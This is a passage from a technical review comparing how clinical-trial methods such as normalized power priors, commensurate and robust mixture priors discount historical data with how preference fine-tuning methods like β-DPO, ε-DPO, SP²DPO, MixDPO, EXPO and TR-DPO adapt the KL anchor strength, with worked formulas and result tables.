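The normalized power prior behaves in nearly the same way. For large trials and a uniform prior, its posterior for a₀ is approximately proportional to √a₀ · exp(−a₀n₀δ²/2), which peaks at 1/(n₀δ²) and has a mean of 3/(n₀δ²). If the two trials' means differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the peak corresponds to 25 borrowed patients, the same as Reznik's cap, and the posterior mean to 75, however many patients the old trial had. The most probable exponent is therefore the right one, and the posterior mean is three times too high. An analyst who fixed the exponent at the posterior mean would lose roughly 0.45 nats.

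Reznik does count the failure to reach 1 under perfect agreement as a genuine loss. When the populations are identical and the new trial is much larger than the old one, using an exponent below 1 costs

(d/2) · [log(1/a₀) − (1 − a₀)]

nats. This is only 0.06 nats for one parameter at a₀ = 0.6. By comparison, full borrowing cost 64 nats more than the best discount in Reznik's most extreme example. For prediction, the title of Pawel and colleagues' paper describes a real but minor defect. It could matter more in a small trial that needs every old patient to reach a usable standard error.

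Shen and colleagues defend the normalized power prior on different grounds. They argue that a posterior for the exponent concentrated at 1 would mean that the two data sets were interchangeable, which is notoriously hard to establish. They also prove that, for normal data of any fixed size, the posterior puts more weight near 1 when the two estimates agree exactly than when they differ.

### Optimised beta priors

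When the trials agree, the data provide little information about the exponent, so its prior has a lasting influence. Shen and colleagues propose choosing that prior by considering two hypothetical outcomes of the new trial, one where the new estimate matches the old and one where it differs by the largest amount the analyst would tolerate. They recommend setting this maximum no higher than the treatment effect in the old study.

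Their first criterion selects the beta prior whose posterior is closest, in KL divergence, to Beta(10, 1) (heavy borrowing) when the trials match and to Beta(1, 10) (light borrowing) at the maximum tolerable difference. The second minimises the average squared error of the estimated effect over the same two cases. In simulations with 30 observations per trial, it reduced that error by 5% to 12% compared with a uniform prior. The gain would probably be smaller at differences other than the two used to choose the prior.

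They apply both criteria to belimumab, a treatment for lupus. Two earlier trials in 1,125 adults gave a pooled effect of 0.481 on the log-odds scale, and a trial in 92 children gave 0.371. The table shows the estimated effect in children under several priors for the exponent:

| Prior for a₀ | Estimate | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 10), light borrowing | 0.44 | 0.28 | −0.13 to 1.00 |
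| Beta(2, 5), optimal for squared error | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.89 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| Beta(5.5, 5.5), optimal for KL | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| Beta(10, 1), heavy borrowing | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.24 to 0.71 |

The estimate barely changes, but its uncertainty more than doubles from the last row to the first, where the interval includes zero. The new data covered only 92 children, so the prior mostly determined how much was borrowed from the adults.

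The two criteria can also disagree about whether to borrow more or less than under a uniform prior. In the lupus example, the KL criterion led to more borrowing and the squared-error criterion to less. The results were reversed in a second example, with two melanoma trials whose estimated effects had opposite signs. Optimised priors are an improvement because they replace a number that is hard to interpret with a clinical question about tolerable differences, but an analyst still has to choose the criterion.

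### Calculating the exponent from the data

Empirical Bayes methods avoid a prior for a₀ altogether. Gravestock and Held proposed in 2017 to use the single exponent under which the new data are most probable. For normally distributed estimates and a flat initial prior, this is

a₀ = s₀² / (δ² − s²)

where δ is the difference between the two estimates and s₀ and s are the standard errors of the old and new ones. The exponent is 1 whenever the formula gives more than 1 or the denominator is not positive. This happens when the observed difference is no larger than its own standard error.

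The two antibiotic trials easily meet this condition, so empirical Bayes pools them completely. If their log risk ratios had differed by 0.2 instead of 0.01, the exponent would have been about 0.1. Pawel and colleagues recommend the method as a pragmatic way around their result. Its weakness is treating a rough estimate of the exponent as exact. If two populations really differ, but by less than the standard error, empirical Bayes will often pool them at full weight.

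Other methods convert a measure of conflict into an exponent:

- Pan and colleagues' calibrated power prior (2017) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new outcomes. A function that the analyst specifies in advance and tunes by simulation turns this gap into an exponent.
- Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2018) and Psioda and Xue (2020) use the P value from Box's check.
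- Ollier and colleagues' adaptive power prior (2020) sets a maximum effective sample size, then adjusts the borrowing using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The tuning matters because a raw measure of conflict makes a poor exponent. If two populations are identical, Box's P is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an analyst who set a₀ equal to P would discard half of a good trial on average, and sometimes nearly all of it.

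Wang and colleagues also object that these methods do not infer the exponent from a probability model of how the populations differ, and that the number of borrowed patients still grows with the size of the old trial. With an old trial of 10,000 patients, even an exponent of 0.05 adds the equivalent of 500 patients, whereas Reznik's cap can be as low as six.

### Modelling the difference between trials

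A commensurate prior gives the old and new trials separate parameters and models the gap between them. Hobbs and colleagues, who introduced it in 2011, centre the new parameter on the old one:

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, 1/τ)

The precision τ controls how much the analysis borrows from the old trial. A very large τ forces the parameters to be equal, which pools the trials, and a τ near zero makes the old trial irrelevant. The analyst gives τ its own prior, often a "spike-and-slab" distribution that combines a narrow peak at high precision with a broad spread over lower values. The new trial's outcomes then update this prior.

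A Bayesian hierarchical model, the kind used for REBYOTA, instead draws both parameters from a common distribution with variance v. For one old trial and normal data, these models are the power prior in another form. Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that a hierarchical model with known v gives the same answer as a power prior with

a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2v/s₀²)

and a commensurate prior matches both when 1/τ = 2v. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, extend the equivalence to unknown exponents. Any prior for v implies a prior for a₀ that leads to the same conclusions about the treatment.

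The formula can make a₀ easier to choose, because a clinician may have an opinion about how much effects vary from trial to trial, but probably not about what power to raise a likelihood to. For the old antibiotic trial, with its standard error of 0.06, an exponent of one-third corresponds to true effects that vary between trials with a standard deviation of 0.06. An exponent of two-thirds corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.03.

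The data can leave this variation very uncertain. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) gives a worked example in which the commensurate prior's precision is estimated at 2.97, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 6.96, an elevenfold range.

### Robust mixture priors

Mixture priors allow for the possibility that the old trial is simply irrelevant. They combine an informative prior from the old data with a vague one:

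p(θ) = (1 − w) · p_old(θ) + w · p_vague(θ)

The analyst fixes w beforehand. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each component's weight by the probability that component gave to the new data, so the old trial loses influence if it predicted them badly. Schmidli and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2014. Its informative component is a meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior, which is a hierarchical model's prediction for the next trial based on all the earlier ones.

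The next table compares three methods on single-arm data. The success rate and the exponent have uniform priors. The mixture gives equal initial weight to a uniform prior and a prior that borrows the old trial in full.

| Old result | New result | Normalized power prior, mean a₀ | Empirical Bayes, a₀ | Mixture, final weight on old trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 0.56 | 1 | 85% |
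| 19 of 43 (REBYOTA placebo, phase 2) | 53 of 85 (phase 3) | 0.44 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 20 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 0.02 | 0 | Practically zero |

All three methods correctly identify the obvious cases. They give different exponents for the REBYOTA arms, where the conflict is borderline. But their estimates of the phase 3 placebo success rate are 59%, 61% and 60%, so the choice of method affects the estimate less than the exponents suggest.

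Making the vague component wider lowers the probability it gives to any particular result, so the old trial keeps more weight even when it predicted the new results poorly. An analyst who picks an extremely vague component to be cautious can end up borrowing more from the old trial.

Making a prior more robust may make little difference when the old data are already weak. *Comparing Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing and Synthetic Control Methods* (2026) tested a MAP prior in a trial with 30 patients per arm. Adding a vague component with a weight of one-half reduced the prior's effective sample size from 8.9 patients to 3.3, but the posterior mean stayed at 0.22, the trial's power at 0.58 and its false-positive rate at 0.03.

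### Generalized power priors

Kimura and Bondell extend the power prior in a way that connects it to mixtures. In the theorem that presents the power prior as a compromise between no borrowing and full borrowing, they replace KL divergence with Amari's α-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, and obtain

p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · [(1 − a₀) + a₀ · L(θ | D₀)^z]^(1/z)

with z = (1 + α)/2. As z approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary power prior. At z = 1, it is a mixture of the initial prior and the posterior from the old trial. Values in between blend the two approaches. The prior conditions only on the old data, and the analyst has to choose both a₀ and α.

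Kimura and Bondell prove that their posterior has some robustness to contaminated data, and report better hazard-ratio estimates and predictions in a survival analysis of the same two melanoma trials. But for any z above 0, multiplying the old likelihood by a constant changes the balance between the two terms in the brackets, which is the same flaw the joint power prior has. An analyst could fix this by first dividing the old likelihood by C(1), the normalising constant at full borrowing. The generalized prior is also harder to work with algebraically than the original, since the posterior for a success rate is generally no longer a beta distribution.

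### One old trial or several

With a single old trial, the hierarchical model is equivalent to a normalized power prior, so it has no inherent advantage. A power prior is then the simpler choice, and the analyst can fix the exponent, estimate it or give it an optimised prior. In each case, the result should come with a sensitivity analysis like the one in the lupus table. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes power, commensurate and robust MAP priors as all sensitive to their discount settings. If clinicians suspect the old trial could be entirely irrelevant, a robust mixture prior expresses that belief more directly.

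Having several old trials is a reason to use a hierarchical model, because the spread among the trials provides information about v. Power priors can also handle several trials by giving each one its own exponent, but there is then very little evidence for estimating each exponent. Shen, Psioda and colleagues developed a version that ties the exponents together through a single global one, and it gives exactly the same answer as the hierarchical model when the data are normally distributed.

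A hierarchical model can still borrow from the wrong trials if most of them agree with the new one and a few do not. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, review methods that discount each source separately:

- **Potential bias models** give each old trial its own bias relative to the new one. A "horseshoe" prior pulls small biases towards zero and leaves large ones alone.
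- **Multisource exchangeability models** consider the different combinations of old trials that might match the new one, then average over them. With ten trials there are 1,024 possible combinations.
- **Dirichlet process mixtures** sort the trials into clusters and borrow from those that share a cluster with the new trial.

In two case studies, Ohigashi and colleagues found that methods with broadly similar estimates of the treatment effect differed in how much they borrowed from each trial. They recommend reporting how much was borrowed from each source alongside the estimate. Chen and colleagues describe the latent exchangeability prior, which discounts individual patients rather than whole trials. It suits an old trial in which only some of the patients resemble the new ones.

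### What the methods cost to compute

A power prior with a fixed exponent needs no special software, because it amounts to an ordinary analysis in which each old patient has a weight of a₀. Analysts usually fit the normalized version with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws thousands of samples from the posterior. This is harder because each new value of a₀ requires a new C(a₀), an integral over all the parameters that has no exact formula outside simple models.

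The standard solution is to calculate C(a₀) in advance at a grid of exponents and interpolate. Ye and colleagues use the identity

log C(a₀) = ∫₀^a₀ E_t[log L(θ | D₀)] dt

where E_t is the average under a power prior with exponent t. Each grid point therefore takes one ordinary fixed-exponent fit. They suggest placing more points near zero, where the curve bends most.

In *On the Computation of Normalized Power Priors*, Chen and Lu (2026) use the joint power prior's flaw as a shortcut for estimating C(a₀). If the analyst fits the joint prior to the old data alone, with a uniform prior for a₀, the resulting distribution of a₀ is proportional to C(a₀), so standard software can estimate the whole function from one run. But in a regression example, nearly all the samples of a₀ fell close to zero, and the estimate was badly wrong at larger exponents. Where it was too low, dividing by it inflated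 the posterior and led to excessive borrowing.

To fix this, they calculate log C(1) separately and join it to the reliable part of the curve with a straight line. Because log C(a₀) is convex, the line lies above the true curve. The remaining error therefore gives too little weight to intermediate exponents and does not recreate the false peak at high ones.

| Method | Best suited to | Work beyond a fixed exponent |
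|---|---|---|
| Normalized power prior | One old trial, or a few with separate exponents | C(a₀) for each old trial |
| Empirical Bayes | One old trial | A search for the most probable exponent |
| Exponent from a conflict statistic | One old trial with a simple outcome | Simulations to tune the conversion |
| Commensurate prior | One old trial, or separate discounts for each coefficient | Sampling extra parameters, but no C(a₀) |
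| Hierarchical model or MAP prior | Several old trials | Sampling extra parameters, but no C(a₀) |
| Robust MAP prior | Several old trials that may all be irrelevant | The probability of the new data under each component |

Designing a trial multiplies the computing time, because statisticians repeat the analysis across many possible results to estimate the trial's power and error rates. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) gives a closed-form approximation that cuts this work to a few minutes. It also finds that robust MAP and robust power priors can achieve the same power and error rates when tuned properly, so computing time is a reasonable basis for choosing between them.

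## Letting the anchor vary during fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning methods also adjust the anchor during training. Some change β to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference, some set it separately for each batch or preference pair, and one replaces the reference itself. Unlike the adaptive trial methods, few of them measure whether the old and new sources agree.

### Holding a target distance

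The idea is older than InstructGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained versions of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary:

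e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One experiment had a target of 8 nats. If β is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 10 nats, a step goes as follows:

1. The relative error is (10 − 8)/8 = 0.25.
2. The limit reduces this to 0.2.
3. The new β is 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.102.

If the divergence then fell to 7 nats, the error would be −0.125 and β would drop to 0.1007. β can change by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. A run of two million samples in batches of 1,024 has about 2,000 steps, which is usually enough for β to adjust.

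The controller tightens the anchor as the evidence against the reference grows and removes it when the evidence and the reference agree, which is the opposite of how a trial method responds to conflict. In the running example, the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.2, annotators prefer A 80% of the time, and the optimum at β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.5. That optimum is 0.22 nats from the reference. If the target is also 0.22 nats and annotators preferred A 94% of the time, the reward gap would double, the controller would double β to 2, and the policy would still give A a probability of 0.5. If annotators instead agreed with the reference and preferred B 80% of the time, the controller would lower β towards zero, because a policy that moves towards B does not get 0.22 nats away from the reference until it is certain of B.

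In real training the target applies to the average over many prompts, so the model still moves further on prompts with clear preferences than on others. An advantage of fixing the total movement is that a developer doesn't need to know the reward model's units, because the controller doubles β if every reward doubles.

A controller can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes this happening with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When β started at 0.05, the reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty came to dominate. Without any penalty, the reward ended higher but the divergence was much larger.

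Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, uses a faster controller for a vision-language model that answers questions by zooming into images, reading text and tracking objects. The target is 0.15 nats per token, with 0.10 to 0.20 as the acceptable band. The rule is a PID controller, a standard engineering design that responds to the current error (e), the running sum of past errors (S) and the change since the last step (Δe):

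new β = β · (1 + 0.30·e + 0.05·S + 0.10·Δe)

If the divergence rose from the target to 0.20, the relative error would be 0.33 and β would rise by 15% in one step. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 8 nats for a 24-token continuation was 0.33 nats per token, so this target is a little under half of theirs.

When Pixelis kept learning from unlabelled test questions, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% over 8,000 updates, with a median divergence of 0.16. Without KL control, the divergence passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This shows that the model needed some anchor, but not that a controller works better than a well-chosen constant. The reference at this stage was a moving average of the policy's recent weights, so KL control limited how fast the policy moved, but the policy could still end up far from where it began.

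### What a larger β does to a single pair

Methods that give each preference pair its own β are harder to interpret. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, write the force with which a DPO pair pushes the policy margin upwards as

β · σ(−β(m − m_ref))

The σ term is the weight that causes premature satisfaction, and β multiplies it. The table shows the force for two values of β as the policy margin rises above the reference margin:

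| m − m_ref (nats) | Force at β = 0.03 | Force at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The pair with the larger β has a gradient ten times as large at the start, but by 20 nats its gradient is almost zero. If all pairs share one β, the larger initial gradient matters little, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients. A larger β then mainly makes training level off closer to the reference, which is why it counts as a stronger anchor. If β varies between pairs, the rescaling cannot remove the differences between their gradients, and pairs with a larger β dominate the early updates.

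Papers therefore describe the effect of a per-pair β differently. He and colleagues associate a small β with staying close to the reference, although a small β across a whole run usually lets the model move further away. Others raise β to make updates more cautious. Both descriptions can be right at different stages of training.

### Setting β from the policy's own margins

*β-DPO* (2024) changes β from batch to batch. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rule is

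β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

M is the average of the reward margins β₀(m − m_ref) over the pairs in a batch. M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α controls how strongly β responds to the difference between M and M₀. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch with a margin of 1.4 against a running average of 1.0 gets a β of 0.12.

Because the rule compares each batch with recent ones, β stays close to β₀ on average. The developer still has to choose the overall strength, and the method only redistributes it across batches. This redistribution may be small, since averages over 128 pairs vary only about one-eleventh as much as single pairs do.

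Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust β for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether a slightly different β would separate the two answers better:

1. Take two values on either side of the current β, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε).
2. Estimate the policy that training would have produced at each value. For the smaller β, this means moving the policy's next-token scores slightly further from the reference's, and for the larger β, slightly closer. Both sets of scores are already available, so this adds no passes through the models.
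3. If the policy margin rises steadily as β falls, use the smaller value for this pair. If it rises steadily as β rises, use the larger one. Otherwise leave β alone.
4. After the update, make the average of the pairs' values the new β.

For answers one token long, the estimated margin is m + ε(m − m_ref) at the smaller β and m − ε(m − m_ref) at the larger β. The test therefore lowers β if the policy has moved towards the label since training began, and raises it if the policy has moved away. For longer answers this is only approximately true. In the running example, once the policy has raised A's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, β falls for pairs where the annotator chose A and rises for pairs where the annotator chose B.

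When training is working, most pairs should be in the first group, so β should drift downwards. With ε = 0.01, if 60% of pairs lowered β and 20% raised it at every step, β would fall to about one-sixth of its starting value over an epoch of 468 batches. Part of the benefit of ε-DPO may therefore come from gradually loosening the anchor for every pair. Comparing it with a schedule that simply lowers β over time would show how much.

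Lee and colleagues found that pairs whose β would rise had smaller average reward margins than pairs whose β would fall, which is the opposite of β-DPO's rule. They argue that confusing pairs should get a stronger training signal, and that β-DPO gives them a weaker one. This makes sense for a difficult pair that is correctly labelled, but if the label is wrong, ε-DPO pushes the model harder towards the mistake.

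### Annotating the pairs in advance

SP²DPO sets β before training begins. He and colleagues had three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) assess each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, using three different prompts. Each assessment scores the size of the quality gap and the confidence that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the two scores and converts the result to a β:

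β = 0.03 + 0.27 · (gap × confidence)

A gap of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 gives a β of 0.22. A gap of 0.2 with a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.057, so that pair influences the model about a quarter as strongly at the start of fine-tuning. The default version takes the median over the prompts and averages over the three models.

He and colleagues prove that multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight cannot reproduce this effect. A weight scales the force by the same factor throughout training, whereas β also changes how soon the force fades.

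The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The random version draws each β uniformly from the same range, 0.03 to 0.3.

| | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.8 | 39.0 | 13.7 | 30.7 |
| Random β | 6.0 | 39.4 | – | 32.0 |
| DPO, best of three values of β | 7.5 | 41.1 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| SP²DPO, default | 6.8 | 41.0 | – | 34.2 |
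| SP²DPO, best version | 7.6 | 42.2 | 31.2 | 34.2 |

The default version beat random values on all three models where He and colleagues tested both, so the annotations contain useful information. It did not beat tuned DPO on any of the three. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of the four models, but He and colleagues chose it from many versions by its benchmark score. The DPO baseline was also easier to beat because its sweep covered only β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, while earlier sweeps on UltraFeedback often found the best β near 0.01.

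SP²DPO saves the developer from sweeping β for each new model, but it requires nine assessments of each pair, or about 540,000 calls to commercial models. That cost makes sense mainly for a dataset that many projects will reuse.

### Treating β as a random quantity

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow an idea from economics, where mixed logit models allow some people to respond more strongly than others to the same difference between options. They replace the fixed β in DPO with a probability distribution and average over it:

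L = −E[log E_β[σ(β(m − m_ref))]]

The loss averages over β first, then over preference pairs. β follows either a lognormal or a gamma distribution, and training adjusts the distribution's parameters along with the policy. If the distribution narrows to a single value, the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss. The lognormal version draws 16 values of β per update and takes 2% longer to train, while the gamma version takes 10% longer.

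Because MixDPO averages over β inside the logarithm, it in effect treats a label that the policy fits badly as a weak preference. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2, and the policy margin for a pair is 20 nats below the reference margin. The label has a probability of 0.27 under the smaller β and 0.02 under the larger, so the smaller β accounts for 94% of the total. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin then has a magnitude of 0.047, compared with 0.115 when β is fixed at its mean of 0.125.

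Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets and compared each result with a supervised fine-tuned version of the same model. PRISM and Community Alignment contain deliberately varied opinions, whereas Anthropic HH covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives raw win rates on 425 test prompts:

| Dataset | Model | DPO (β = 0.1) | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
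| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Only three of the gains are statistically significant, all with Pythia. The gamma version also had significant losses of 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, which makes it the safer choice. But Imai and colleagues used DPO's common default β without tuning it for each dataset, so some of the gains may come from a better average β.

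MixDPO seems to be the closest counterpart to the normalized power prior. Both average over an unknown strength and favour values that predict the data well, but the strength means something different in each. A discount exponent of 0 in the power prior removes the old trial and leaves the new one at full strength. In DPO, β multiplies both the policy margin and the reference margin, so a β of 0 removes both and the model predicts that people choose at random. Imai and colleagues accordingly interpret β as the strength of people's preferences, not as trust in the reference.

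The exponent is also a single number for the whole old trial, whereas MixDPO allows a different β for every comparison. Thousands of comparisons provide some information about how much preference strength varies, and the fitted variance did shrink faster on Anthropic HH than on the two more varied datasets. But they cannot determine the average β, because doubling every difference between the policy and reference margins while halving every β leaves the loss unchanged. The fitted average therefore depends partly on how far the policy has moved when training stops, so a statistician could not use it as an estimate of how much to trust the reference.

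### Loosening the anchor when the model fails

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, adapt β in reinforcement learning on maths problems, where a program checks each answer. They multiply β by a factor that depends on the share of correct answers in the batch:

β_batch = β · (1 + tanh(accuracy)) / 2

With their β of 0.02, this gives 0.010 if every answer is wrong, 0.015 if half are right, and 0.018 if all are right. Lin and colleagues reason that a batch of failures shows the reference to be a poor guide, so the policy should be allowed to move further from it. They take success as a sign that the reference is useful and that the policy should stay near it.

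EXPO also changes which problems the model practises on, favouring those it solves about half the time. An ablation with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base separates the two changes. The score is the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed β, uniform sampling | 74.0 |
| Adaptive β only | 75.2 |
| New sampling only | 76.3 |
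| Both | 76.7 |

Adaptive β adds 1.1 points on its own and 0.4 when added to the new sampling. The 1.1-point gain comes entirely from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 63% to 73%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so that is three more problems solved. Scores on three of the other five benchmarks fell slightly.

The factor also never exceeds 0.88, so the adaptive anchor is always weaker than the fixed one. A constant β of about 0.015 might have done equally well, but the experiment didn't test one, so it is weak evidence for adapting β to accuracy.

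### Moving the reference

TR-DPO keeps β fixed and updates the reference instead. The name refers to a trust region, the area around a model within which an update is considered safe. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two versions. The soft update blends a small share of the policy's weights into the reference at every step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

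The hard update replaces the reference with the current policy after a set number of steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a fixed reference becomes stale as the policy improves, and the penalty for leaving it grows until it blocks further progress. In the DPO loss, the weight σ(−β(m − m_ref)) shrinks. A hard update makes the policy margin m equal to the reference margin m_ref, which returns the weight to 0.5.

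A moving reference also weakens the tie to the original model. In the running example at β = 2, one complete round of training raises A's probability from 0.2 to 0.33. If that policy becomes the new reference, a second round raises it to 0.5, which is the optimum at β = 1 with the original reference. Four rounds give 0.8 and ten give 0.996. Running k complete rounds at strength β gives the same result as one round at β/k. In practice, the reference is updated before training reaches the optimum, so the policy drifts more slowly. TR-DPO limits the speed of this drift but not its total distance, which depends on how long training runs.

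Lee and colleagues found results consistent with this account. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic HH at four values of β, then compared each policy's win rate with its divergence from the original reference. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from that reference than DPO and ε-DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same divergence.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* gives a reason to accept the extra movement. In its comparison, DPO made answers unlike those in the training data more likely, while TR-DPO made them less likely and made the preferred answers more likely.

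### AdaDPO and the value of a careful sweep

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) designed AdaDPO to balance gradients rather than to adapt the anchor. They observed that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. If the policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient on the rejected answer's probability is five times as large. AdaDPO leaves β unchanged for the rejected answer. For the preferred answer, it multiplies β by how many times larger the preferred-to-rejected probability ratio is under the policy than under the reference, up to a factor of 2. The main experiments use a version that calculates this factor for each token.

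AdaDPO's factor starts at 1 for every pair, whether or not the reference agrees with the label, so it does not measure conflict between the two. It also breaks the link to the KL penalty. In the derivation of DPO, the term β log Z cancels because both answers have the same coefficient, but it remains when the coefficients differ. AdaDPO therefore has no single anchor coefficient to compare with the others.

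Its experiments are still useful here, because Chen and colleagues tuned plain DPO with unusual care, training Llama 3 8B Instruct at 16 combinations of β and learning rate. Lee and colleagues had compared adaptive methods on the same model, taking the β-DPO and TR-DPO scores from the original papers:

| Method | Source of scores | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | Lee and colleagues | 26.0 | 22.3 |
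| DPO | Lee and colleagues | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | Lee and colleagues | 43.4 | – |
| TR-DPO, hard update | Lee and colleagues | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft update | Lee and colleagues | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | Lee and colleagues | 46.4 | 36.7 |
| Before preference training | Chen and colleagues | 28.5 | 26.3 |
| DPO, best of 16 | Chen and colleagues | 46.4 | 42.9 |
| AdaDPO, best of 16 | Chen and colleagues | 48.3 | 41.5 |

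The starting model scored higher in the second set of tests, so gains are easier to compare than final scores. On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO gained 20.4 points, carefully tuned DPO gained 17.9, and the DPO in Lee and colleagues' table gained 14.3. On Arena-Hard, tuned DPO gained 16.6 points and ε-DPO gained 14.4. Choosing the best of 16 runs by test score somewhat inflates DPO's gains. Even so, a developer who has enough compute for a sweep should run one first, and expect only a modest further gain from an adaptive method.

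### What disagreement does to the anchor

Trial methods borrow less from earlier data when it conflicts with the new data, because the analyst wants to know about the new patients. In preference fine-tuning, a conflict may mean that either the reference or the label is wrong, and fine-tuning methods differ in which they assume is more likely.

| Method | Response to disagreement | What it controls |
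|---|---|---|
| KL controller | Raises β if the reward pulls the policy past the target | Distance travelled |
| EXPO | Lowers β if the policy's answers fail the checker | Weight of the reference |
| β-DPO | Lowers β for batches the policy fits poorly | Weight of the reference, batch by batch |
| SP²DPO | Lowers β if annotator models doubt the label | Weight of the reference, and each label's push |
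| MixDPO | Favours smaller values of β for pairs the policy fits badly | Each label's push |
| ε-DPO | Raises β for pairs on which the policy has moved away from the label | Weight of the reference, and each label's push |
| TR-DPO | None | Speed of movement |

EXPO is the closest to a trial method. Its answer checker is a reliable source of new information, so it counts failure as evidence against the reference and loosens the anchor. HyPO also gives the new data priority over the reference, by ignoring the reference margin when it contradicts the label.

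SP²DPO and MixDPO treat disagreement as a sign of a noisy or weak label, and both use a smaller β in such cases. This mainly weakens the label's push on the policy early in training, which keeps the policy nearer the reference, even though a smaller β normally means a weaker anchor. β-DPO has a similar effect on confusing batches, although it raises β elsewhere to make updates cautious where the margin is already large. ε-DPO instead strengthens the push from confusing pairs. The KL controller also tightens the anchor under disagreement, but only because the policy has moved too far, regardless of label quality.

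β-DPO, ε-DPO and MixDPO also share a blind spot. Each depends on m − m_ref, which is zero for every pair when training starts from the reference. A pair whose reference margin is −30 looks the same as one whose margin is +30. What these methods detect later is whether the policy is learning a label easily, which depends on the other pairs and the learning rate as well as on the reference. A statistician checking for prior-data conflict would look at the reference margin itself, which all three subtract out.

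The better response should depend on how reliable the labels are. Loosening the anchor under disagreement makes sense when the labels come from a reliable checker or expert annotators, but it could multiply the mistakes in labels from a small model or hurried contractors. A developer could find the error rate at which the better rule changes by flipping a known share of labels and training with both kinds of rule, or could calibrate the weights on a small set of gold labels.

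## What goes wrong when the anchor is too strong or too weak

Sweeps and adaptive rules can both settle on a poor strength, and the harm depends on whether the anchor is too strong or too weak. A statistician who borrows too much from earlier trials lets past patients' data determine the new trial's result, while one who borrows too little has to recruit more new patients than necessary. A developer who anchors too strongly gets a model that repeats the reference's mistakes. Anchoring too weakly can lead to repetitive answers, high scores that don't reflect better answers, or the loss of skills the reference had.

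### When old patients decide the result

*WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which borrowing makes an inconclusive trial look positive. In the new trial, 46.6% of treated patients and 43.5% of control patients respond, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.105). The historical control response rate is 40%. Adding the historical data with any of three mixture priors brings p below 0.05.

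Two of the three priors are adaptive and should borrow less when the data conflict. For one of these, the self-adapting mixture prior, the analyst has to specify how large a difference would matter clinically. In the example this is 10 percentage points, so a gap of 3.5 points probably reduces the borrowing very little.

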